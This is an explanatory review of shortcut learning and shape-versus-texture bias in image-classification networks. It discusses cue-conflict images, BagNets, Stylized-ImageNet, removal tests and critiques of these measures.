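In an invented example, three rules can label photographs of birds. A background rule needs 50 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per image. A bird rule, which uses the animal's body, needs 500 bits to describe and 0.05 extra bits per image. A third rule uses the bird's body and also recognises the individual places where the photographs were taken. It needs 2,500 bits to describe and 0.01 extra bits per image.

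| Training images | Background rule | Bird rule | Bird and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 505 | 2,501 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 550 | 2,510 |
| 1,800 | 590 | 590 | 2,518 |
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 50,000 | 15,050 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,050 | 5,500 | 3,500 |

The bird rule takes 450 more bits to describe than the background rule but saves 0.25 bits per image, so it gives the shorter total message only above 450 / 0.25 = 1,800 images. With fewer images, the background rule gives the shorter message even though it predicts less well.

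Above 50,000 images, training favours the third rule. If one lake has mostly ducks, recognising the lake helps to label a blurred photograph taken there. A rule that includes the appearance of many separate places needs a long description, which is worthwhile only when there are many photographs from those places. Knowing those places doesn't help at a new lake and may mislead, so a network that has learned them can do worse there than one that uses only the bird. More data from the same places can therefore remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complicated one. Data from more varied places instead make the simple shortcut less predictive, so training favours the bird rule with fewer images.

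Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each picture also had a colour, which was easy to learn but only partly predicted the label. A small watermark at the picture's edge was highly predictive but harder to learn, because each group of pictures had its own set of patterns. In one series of experiments, networks trained on few pictures relied on colour and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. In another, networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark at larger amounts. Increasing the number of watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark, as the theory predicts. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

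To calculate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label and measured how quickly they learned that feature. The theory therefore uses how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict which one they will use when several compete. It does not explain why networks learn colour faster than shape. It also assumes that candidate rules share no features, but features in real photographs overlap.

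The account may also explain why pretraining, or training a network on a large general collection before the task, can reduce shortcut learning. A pretrained network may already respond to the shapes of animals, so it has less of the bird rule left to learn. If pretraining cut the information needed to learn the bird rule in the example from 500 bits to 140, and left the background rule unchanged, training would favour the bird rule with more than 360 images, instead of more than 1,800.

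### The choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic optimiser, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Muon is a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. It treats each weight update as a combination of separate directions and makes the change equally large in all of them.

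*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Muon. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. Several earlier papers had concluded that SGD's preference for dominant patterns makes it more prone to shortcuts than Muon.

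Dragutinović and colleagues used two optimizers, SGD and Muon, to train a small image network on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each picture, in a position that identified the digit, so the network could use either cue. They then tested the trained networks on digits with the pixel in the wrong position. The network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter in training, the advantage shifted to Muon, which gave better results on digits without a pixel.

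The effect of the optimiser therefore depends on which feature is dominant. SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which helps when that is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel. Muon learns both together, which limits the damage from a strong shortcut but also means it learns a weak one that SGD would have learned late. The experiment was small and used one artificial shortcut. The comparison across brightness levels also used each network's highest accuracy on digits without the pixel, taken from any point in training. A developer who did not know about the shortcut could not use this test to decide when to stop training.

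### Whether a shortcut is an error

Calling a cue a shortcut implies that the network should have used something else. One can object that training rewards only accurate predictions, so a network that uses any predictive cue has done what its developers asked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make this argument about adversarial examples, which are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. They write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature.

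Their evidence comes from an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took each training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another category, such as "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained classifier identified the picture as a cat, then recorded "cat" as its label. To a person, the resulting training set looks like photographs with wrong labels. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

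When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new categories at random, the networks classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. In a second version, the researchers gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. A network that relied on what people can see in these pictures would misclassify ordinary photographs, yet the networks still scored 43.7%. The networks must have learned from patterns in the tiny changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

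Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of usable visible information in the random version. That cannot explain the result for the second version, where visible information would lower the score. They also note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such predictive patterns, so these patterns are only one cause of adversarial examples. People can sometimes see what fools a classifier. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance for adversarial images made by two particular methods.

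The objection is right about the patterns in this experiment, which predict the correct labels of new photographs from the same source, but it does not cover every case of shortcut learning. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained scored 95% on new examples when 100% was possible. Hermann and colleagues measured shortcut bias, defined as how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best classifier for the same data does. In both cases the networks predicted less accurately than they could have.

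In other cases the shortcut does improve accuracy on data like the training data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest loss on new examples from the same source also leaves the model relying on the background. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time, while colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on this set in the usual way, and it was right on 91.1% of the training pictures but only 23.7% of test pictures in which the link with colour was reversed. When they trained another network with a penalty on large outputs, which reduces gradient starvation, test accuracy rose to 68.4% but training accuracy fell to 70.0%. They had used the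 test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

People prefer the second network because they wanted a digit classifier, but the usual training objective does not include that goal. They assume that a 7 in another colour is still a 7, but the labels do not encode this.

In some cases the missing part of the concept can still be learned from the training examples. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, so a network can predict every move in the book from the arrows. They argue that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, but leaves the network with no incentive to learn chess, even though the book contains the positions it would need. Better training methods could help here without anyone specifying the right cue.

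The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are a harder case, because they are useful for prediction and only human expectations count against them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build such expectations into training explicitly. Adversarial training is one way to do this. It replaces the ordinary loss with

E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ],

so that the network must give the right label even after the most harmful change δ from an allowed set Δ. The developer has to choose the set. If Δ contains all very small changes to the pixels, the objective now includes something that the labels left out, namely that such a change cannot turn a dog into a cat.

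## Images in which shape and texture disagree

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so you can't tell from a correct label which one a classifier relied on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to image networks. People usually labeled these images by shape, and the networks usually labeled them by texture. This test is still the most widely used measure of texture bias.

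### The conflict experiment

The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all published between 2012 and 2015. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' predictions to 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each category, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each category. The texture of an animal was a close-up of its skin or fur. The texture of a manufactured object was often a photograph of many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles. All four networks labelled every one of these photographs correctly. The researchers then combined objects and textures by style transfer, a method that gives one image the surface patterns of another while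 keeping the arrangement of its parts. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, which limits how long the brain can keep processing the image. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them to choose the category they saw and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

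The measure counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

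In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues asked ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. These participants still gave a substantial share of shape answers, so the preference for shape is hard to suppress. Children show a similar preference when they extend a new name to objects of the same shape. The preference is a good example of an implicit default, because nobody told the participants that an animal's outline counts for more than its skin.

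### Silhouettes and edges

In a simpler test from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues removed texture instead of replacing it, by turning the 160 object photographs into black silhouettes and into line drawings of their edges. People and networks had recognised almost all of the original photographs, and did equally well when these were in greyscale. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on edges.

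This result fits a texture bias, but it could also arise because the network was trained on photographs, not line drawings. Networks often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, whatever cue they rely on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore based their main claim on the conflict images, which look more like photographs and always contain a texture the network could classify.

A second set of conflict images used textures cut to the outlines of objects. People again answered mostly by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The percentages therefore depend partly on how the images are made.

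### What the training data allow

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without access to whole objects. They altered ResNet-50 to process each 224-pixel-wide image only through square patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, a BagNet, calculates the evidence for each category in each patch and averages it over all patches, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. Five unconnected wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle does.

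BagNets using 33-pixel patches ranked the correct ImageNet category among their top five answers for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel patches they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the useful patches had little to do with the object. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

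Ordinary networks resembled BagNets to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, keeping their local patterns but destroying the overall shapes. This made the photographs much harder for people to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another test, VGG-16 came close to simply adding up the evidence from distant parts of an image, as a BagNet does. Deeper networks departed further from simple addition.

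BagNets show that most ImageNet photographs can be labelled from local information, without overall shape. But a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak, so this doesn't show that texture alone is enough.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether ResNet-50 could learn to use shape if texture stopped being useful. They built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the object's shape, but texture no longer predicted the label. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

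The table gives the share of images for which the correct category was among the network's top five answers.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
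| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNets did far worse on the stylised images, so the new dataset requires a network to combine information across larger areas. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the stylised images, while the network trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The comparison favours the second network, which started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

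Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The experiment does show that ResNet-50's design allows it to learn shape. But ImageNet photographs also contain shapes, so the data allowed the bias without making it inevitable. All four of the original networks learned from the same photographs, yet their shape bias ranged from 17% to 43%. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection, had a similar texture bias, so the problem is not limited to ImageNet.

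### Shape bias in later models

The four original networks are now more than ten years old. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on the conflict images, and none matched people's shape bias. Shape bias rose with larger training sets and with vision transformers, which can compare every part of an image directly with every other part.

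Adversarial training also raised shape bias, and stronger versions raised it more. But the higher shape bias did not make the networks more similar to human vision in general. They became more vulnerable to random distortions such as noise, and their accuracy fell by half when the images were rotated by 90 degrees.

By 2023 some models had come close to the human figure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87%, then a record, for a very large transformer trained on about four billion images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos soon passed it in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), using models built to generate pictures from text. To classify an image with such a model, they added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it from the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then from the same prompt for each other category. They chose the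 category whose reconstruction came closest to the original. Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% and Imagen 99%. Parti, which generates images by a different method and so needed no added noise, scored 92%.

The noise may explain part of this, because it hides fine detail more than large shapes. When Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Adding the noise during testing as well raised it to 78%, but accuracy on 17 altered image sets fell from 56% to 43%. Imagen also received the images at only 64 by 64 pixels, which may have removed some of the texture.

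Their results for CLIP, which matches images with captions, show that one network's shape bias can depend on how the categories are worded. It was 80% with a single wording for each category. Using the average of 80 wordings lowered it to 57% but raised accuracy on the 17 altered sets from 55% to 71%.

Small networks can now reach a high shape bias too. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, faint and low in colour, as a newborn sees them, and gradually became clear. The strongest version raised shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The gradual increase in contrast had the largest effect. On its own, it produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for the gradual reduction in blur.

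Ordinary training still tends to produce a texture bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found one in standard image networks, though language guidance moved them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested networks trained partly to classify images and partly to generate them. It reports that the balance between shape and texture varied greatly across object categories, which a model's average can hide.

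### Problems with the conflict test

The test assumes that each image contains one clear shape and one clear texture, and that the two are about equally easy to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the images do not meet this condition.

One fault is that the texture cue also contains some shape. A crowd of bottles includes their outlines, and style transfer can carry pieces of these into the combined image. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on the texture of each category with their accuracy on its silhouettes and edges. If the texture cue contained only texture, these accuracies should have been unrelated, but they were correlated. The shape cue was also imperfect, since networks' accuracy on it followed their accuracy on edges but not on silhouettes. It may therefore measure local contours better than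 overall form.

The two cues also differ in strength. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keys disappear. When 22 people tried to name both cues in a sample of the images, they were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42%. Kim and colleagues measured agreement among the participants using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some of this disagreement may come from the participants rather than the images, since people in the original experiment also found it hard to ignore shape when asked to.

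Texture has a further advantage in these images because it fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested ordinary networks on versions with the background texture removed. This moved their scores towards shape as much as training on stylised images does on the original test. The result fits the theory of availability, since networks tend to rely more on a cue that covers more pixels. The icons may have biased the human results towards shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that participants answered by clicking on pictures that had the shapes of the objects.

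The formula ignores images that the network classifies by neither shape nor texture, so it can hide large differences between networks. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture has the same shape bias, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. A model's shape bias can also rise only because the model has become worse at recognising texture.

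Finally, the test ignores most of the labels a network can give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not among the test's 16 categories, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks gave a label matching the shape for only 4% of the conflict images and one matching the texture for 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. The restriction to 16 categories can raise or lower the measured shape bias. Allowing all labels lowered ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to below 20%, but raised that of a strongly adversarially trained version from 74% to 90%.

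### Measuring each cue separately

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and their images show only contours, in white on black. The other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive surface, and their images show rearranged patches cut from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

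The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of 1,000 categories. For N images, where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i,

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct answer first, 0.5 if it ranks it second and 0.01 if it ranks it hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for shape and texture, so a network can score high or low on both. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50.

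| Training | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet plus Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Blended and partly erased photographs | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network looks by far the most reliant on shape when tested on the conflict images, but it recognises shape less well than the ordinary network when each cue is tested separately. The network trained on blended and erased photographs has the lowest shape bias but the highest shape sensitivity. The ordinary network, the standard example of texture bias, is about equally sensitive to shape and texture.

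Damaging a network can also make it seem to rely more on shape. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with less and less precision, shape bias on the conflict images rose, even though accuracy and sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

These results may also explain why researchers disagree about whether shape bias improves accuracy. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and accuracy across 624 ImageNet models, so shape bias accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. On the conflict images, Kim and colleagues found a positive relation when they compared different network designs but a negative one among ResNet-50s trained in different ways. With REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s tended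 to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its white contours on black are as unlike photographs as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had found hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks do fairly well on their images, correctly identifying 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on the first choice. But low shape sensitivity could still partly reflect a network's trouble with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

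The choice of categories also affects the scores, because the shape score comes from objects with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture score from objects with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer had a statistically significant effect. They also judged their test partly by whether its results matched their expectations, including that adversarial training should favour neither shape nor texture. That expectation is disputable, so meeting it is limited evidence that the test is right.

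### Preference and reliance

A conflict image gives good evidence that a network uses texture. If the network labels a photograph "cat" but changes the label to "elephant" when elephant skin replaces the fur, the change in texture caused the change in label. This result provides much less evidence about whether the network uses shape.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and that in photographs of cats the fur contributes 3 points and the shape 2. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network classifies the image as an elephant. If every image worked this way, the network's shape bias would be 0%, even though shape supplied two fifths of the evidence in ordinary photographs. If texture's contribution fell from 3 to 1.9, shape bias would rise to 100% without any change in how the network responds to shape.

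Real networks with similar shape bias can differ in how well they detect shape. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 6% for the BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 11% for VGG-16, but their shape sensitivities were 0.24 and 0.55. The BagNet can hardly detect the overall shape of a large object, while VGG-16 recognises many shapes but usually classifies by texture when the two disagree. The conflict test alone therefore does not show whether a network lacks a feature or detects it but gives more weight to another cue.

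The result also depends on which feature conflicts with shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested whether an ImageNet network matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The network matched by shape 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another. A network can therefore favour shape over colour even if it favours texture over shape.

A high shape bias does not show that a network uses shape the way people do. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a larger shape, which people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3%. Their own network, trained on gradually clearer images, did so in 36.2%. The network trained on stylised images is among the most shape-biased on the conflict test, but its internal activity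 grouped these pictures mainly by scene. It may have learned to follow local contours, which survive style transfer, without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

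## Images with one kind of information removed

A conflict image contains two cues that point to different categories, and it shows which cue has more influence on a network's answer. In ordinary photographs the cues usually agree, so the network might lose little accuracy without the more influential cue. Researchers can test this by removing one kind of information, such as surface texture, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

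In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues tested 12 networks and 20 people on images with one kind of information removed. They concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and much less on texture.

### Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale

The experiment used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. To remove shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. They removed what they called global shape with a 3×3 grid. Its tiles are about 75 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up the object's outline but can leave a part such as a head whole. They removed what they called local shape with a 6×6 grid, which has tiles about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the parts as well.

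A bilateral filter removed texture by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur or brickwork but keeps strong edges. Converting the photographs to greyscale removed colour.

Burgert and colleagues checked these changes by measuring texture as the fine detail left in each image, and shape as how closely its edges matched those of the original. On a scale where the original scores 1, filtered images scored 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape. Shuffling a 6×6 grid left all of the texture but reduced the shape score to 0.18. Each change therefore affected its target most, but shuffling removed a larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture.

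Each person saw only one version of a photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
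| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than any other change for both people and networks, but the standard ResNet-50 lost far more than people did. The newer training method, which runs longer and alters the training images more heavily, removed much of that difference without changing the network's design. Elaborate modern training does not always help this much, since EfficientNet also had it and kept only 24% of its accuracy.

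CLIP's results were closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages a network to rely on meaning instead of fine visual detail. But DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet labels, kept 73% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, so captions may account for little of CLIP's advantage.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then tested ResNet-50s on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The collections have different numbers of categories, so guessing is right more often on some than on others. They corrected for this with the formula

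relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With ten categories, for example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% scores (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. The medical networks lost a great deal of accuracy without colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the others did, and also lost accuracy without colour. Many of their categories, such as fields and residential areas, have a characteristic texture but no characteristic outline.

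Texture can therefore be a core feature in one field and a shortcut in another. The removal test measures only how much a network depends on a cue, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the network should depend on it.

The retina network's low starting accuracy limits the comparison. It averaged only 44% across categories on unaltered photographs, so it had little room to fall. The results also depended on earlier training. When the researchers started the satellite networks from weights trained on ImageNet, some lost up to 20% less accuracy from the removal of texture or colour, and some lost slightly more from shuffling.

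### Weaknesses of the removal test

Burgert and colleagues selected most of the 800 photographs by taking those that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, so a network can still classify them correctly without one of those cues. When the researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average relative accuracy was only 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore mattered more than the main experiment suggests, although local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape.

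Relative scores can also hide differences in accuracy. EfficientNet and the standard ResNet-50 both identified about 76% of the smoothed photographs, calculated by multiplying each network's accuracy on the original photographs by the share it kept without texture. EfficientNet's relative score makes it look less dependent on texture, because it kept 89% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 80%. But EfficientNet was right on only 86% of the original photographs, compared with 95% for the ResNet-50.

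The researchers also scored the networks more strictly than they scored people, counting an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they instead took the most probable category as the network's answer, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's. The order of the cues stayed the same.

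A more serious problem is that shuffling also adds straight edges to the image, at the borders between tiles. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from shuffled images onto photographs whose tiles were still in place. With an 8×8 grid, the borders alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The newer ResNet-50 scored 87% with the borders of a 4×4 grid and 84% with full shuffling, so most of its loss at that size may come from the borders. Its training also included pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in from other photographs, which may have made it less sensitive to such edges.

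The changes also differ in strength. Smoothing that leaves half the texture and shuffling that leaves a fifth of the shape are not equal tests of the two cues. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They first described each image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, without using any of the networks under test. They then calculated

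J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories),

which is large when images of the same category have similar measurements and images of different categories do not. The damage done by a change is 1 − J_altered / J_original. If smoothing lowered J from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the damage would be 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture by blurring images and disrupted shape by smoothly warping them. When blurred and warped images had similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy on the blurred ones. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

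The reversal has its own weaknesses. Blurring removes contours as well as texture, and warping bends contours rather than cutting them as shuffling does. The damage score may also overstate the harm from warping, because moving a pattern within the image changes the measurements even if the object remains easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues did not test how well people recognised the images, which would have helped to settle this. The results are therefore strong evidence that networks depend on local shape when tiles are shuffled, but weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture in general.

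Kim and colleagues raise a further doubt after using the removal test to compare ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The test did not show the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training encouraged them to use shape.

### Background texture and answer icons

Burgert and colleagues also objected that texture filled the background of the images in the conflict experiment and that people answered by clicking on icons shaped like the objects. Tartaglini and co-authors had already raised both objections.

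Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect of the background by fading it to white in six steps. They borrowed their task from studies of children's word learning. Each trial used a reference image, a second image with the same shape but a different texture, and a third with the same texture but a different shape. They counted a trial as a choice of shape if the network's internal activity for the reference was closer to its activity for the same-shape image than to its activity for the same-texture image.

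An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white background. Vision transformers and a network trained on video from a camera worn by a young child reached 70% to 80%. The original classification procedure gave a similar pattern, so the new task does not explain the change.

However, an untrained ResNet-50 also often chose shape. Matching shapes came from the same source photograph and covered the same pixels, so a network could match them without learning anything about objects. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the networks still chose shape more often than texture. But with unfamiliar shapes and textures, they chose shape less often, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. The background therefore explains much, but probably not all, of the texture bias in the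 conflict test.

The effect of the icons is harder to judge. Someone who noticed both the cat's outline and the elephant's skin may have chosen "cat" because the outline matched an icon. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead, but their photographs contained no conflicting cues, so their results do not show how much the icons mattered. In the control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people tried to answer by texture and still often chose shape, but that experiment used icons too. Repeating the conflict experiment with written names would test the icons' effect directly.

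### Whole shapes and their parts

"Shape" can mean the contour of a hammer's claw or the arrangement of its head and handle. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks use both. They worked mainly with VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and counted a response as correct if the correct label was among the network's five most probable.

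VGG-19 recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes but only 2 of 40 outline drawings, although people recognised all the drawings easily. Its mistakes suggested that it was responding to short stretches of contour. For example, it labelled a bear with straightened edges "warplane" and "studio couch". A warplane has a very different overall shape from a bear, but its outline also contains long straight edges joined by short curves.

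Baker and colleagues then made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that the network had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they rearranged the object's parts, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall shape. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. They showed the images to people for one second.

| Silhouette | VGG-19 | People |
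|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

This reversal comes from only six images and one network. The jagged edge disturbed the contours but also added fine detail, and VGG-19 may have treated it as fur, since some of its wrong answers were curly-haired dogs. People may also have recognised some of the rearranged parts but been unwilling to name the whole object. One participant, for example, described the violin as "pieces of a broken guitar".

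People's 23% here looks inconsistent with Burgert and colleagues' finding that people kept 97% of their accuracy on photographs shuffled in a 3×3 grid. The results probably differ because the photographs still contained faces, fur, colour and scenery, while the silhouettes contained only an outline. People can use overall shape without needing it when other cues are present. A removal test measures how much accuracy depends on a feature given what remains in the image, so a small loss does not show that people or networks ignore the feature.

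### How texture can win while local shape matters more

A network can prefer texture in conflict images and still depend more on local shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose local shape in a photograph of a cat contributes 2 points of evidence for "cat" and fur contributes 1.5, while the strongest wrong category has 1.8. "Cat" still wins by 2 to 1.8 if the fur is removed, but loses by 1.5 to 1.8 if local shape is removed. Now suppose elephant skin covers both the cat and the background, and the larger area doubles the contribution of texture to 3 points. The network then answers "elephant", by 3 points to 2.

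Burgert and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a network relying on local shape may give the "texture" answer because the textures still contain small shapes.

In either case, the network may not be using the overall form that people use. The 6×6 shuffle cannot show whether it is, because the shuffle also destroys so much local information. BagNets classify from patches at most 33 pixels wide, so they have no access to overall form, but the shuffle would still break up most of their patches. Only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie inside a single tile of the grid.

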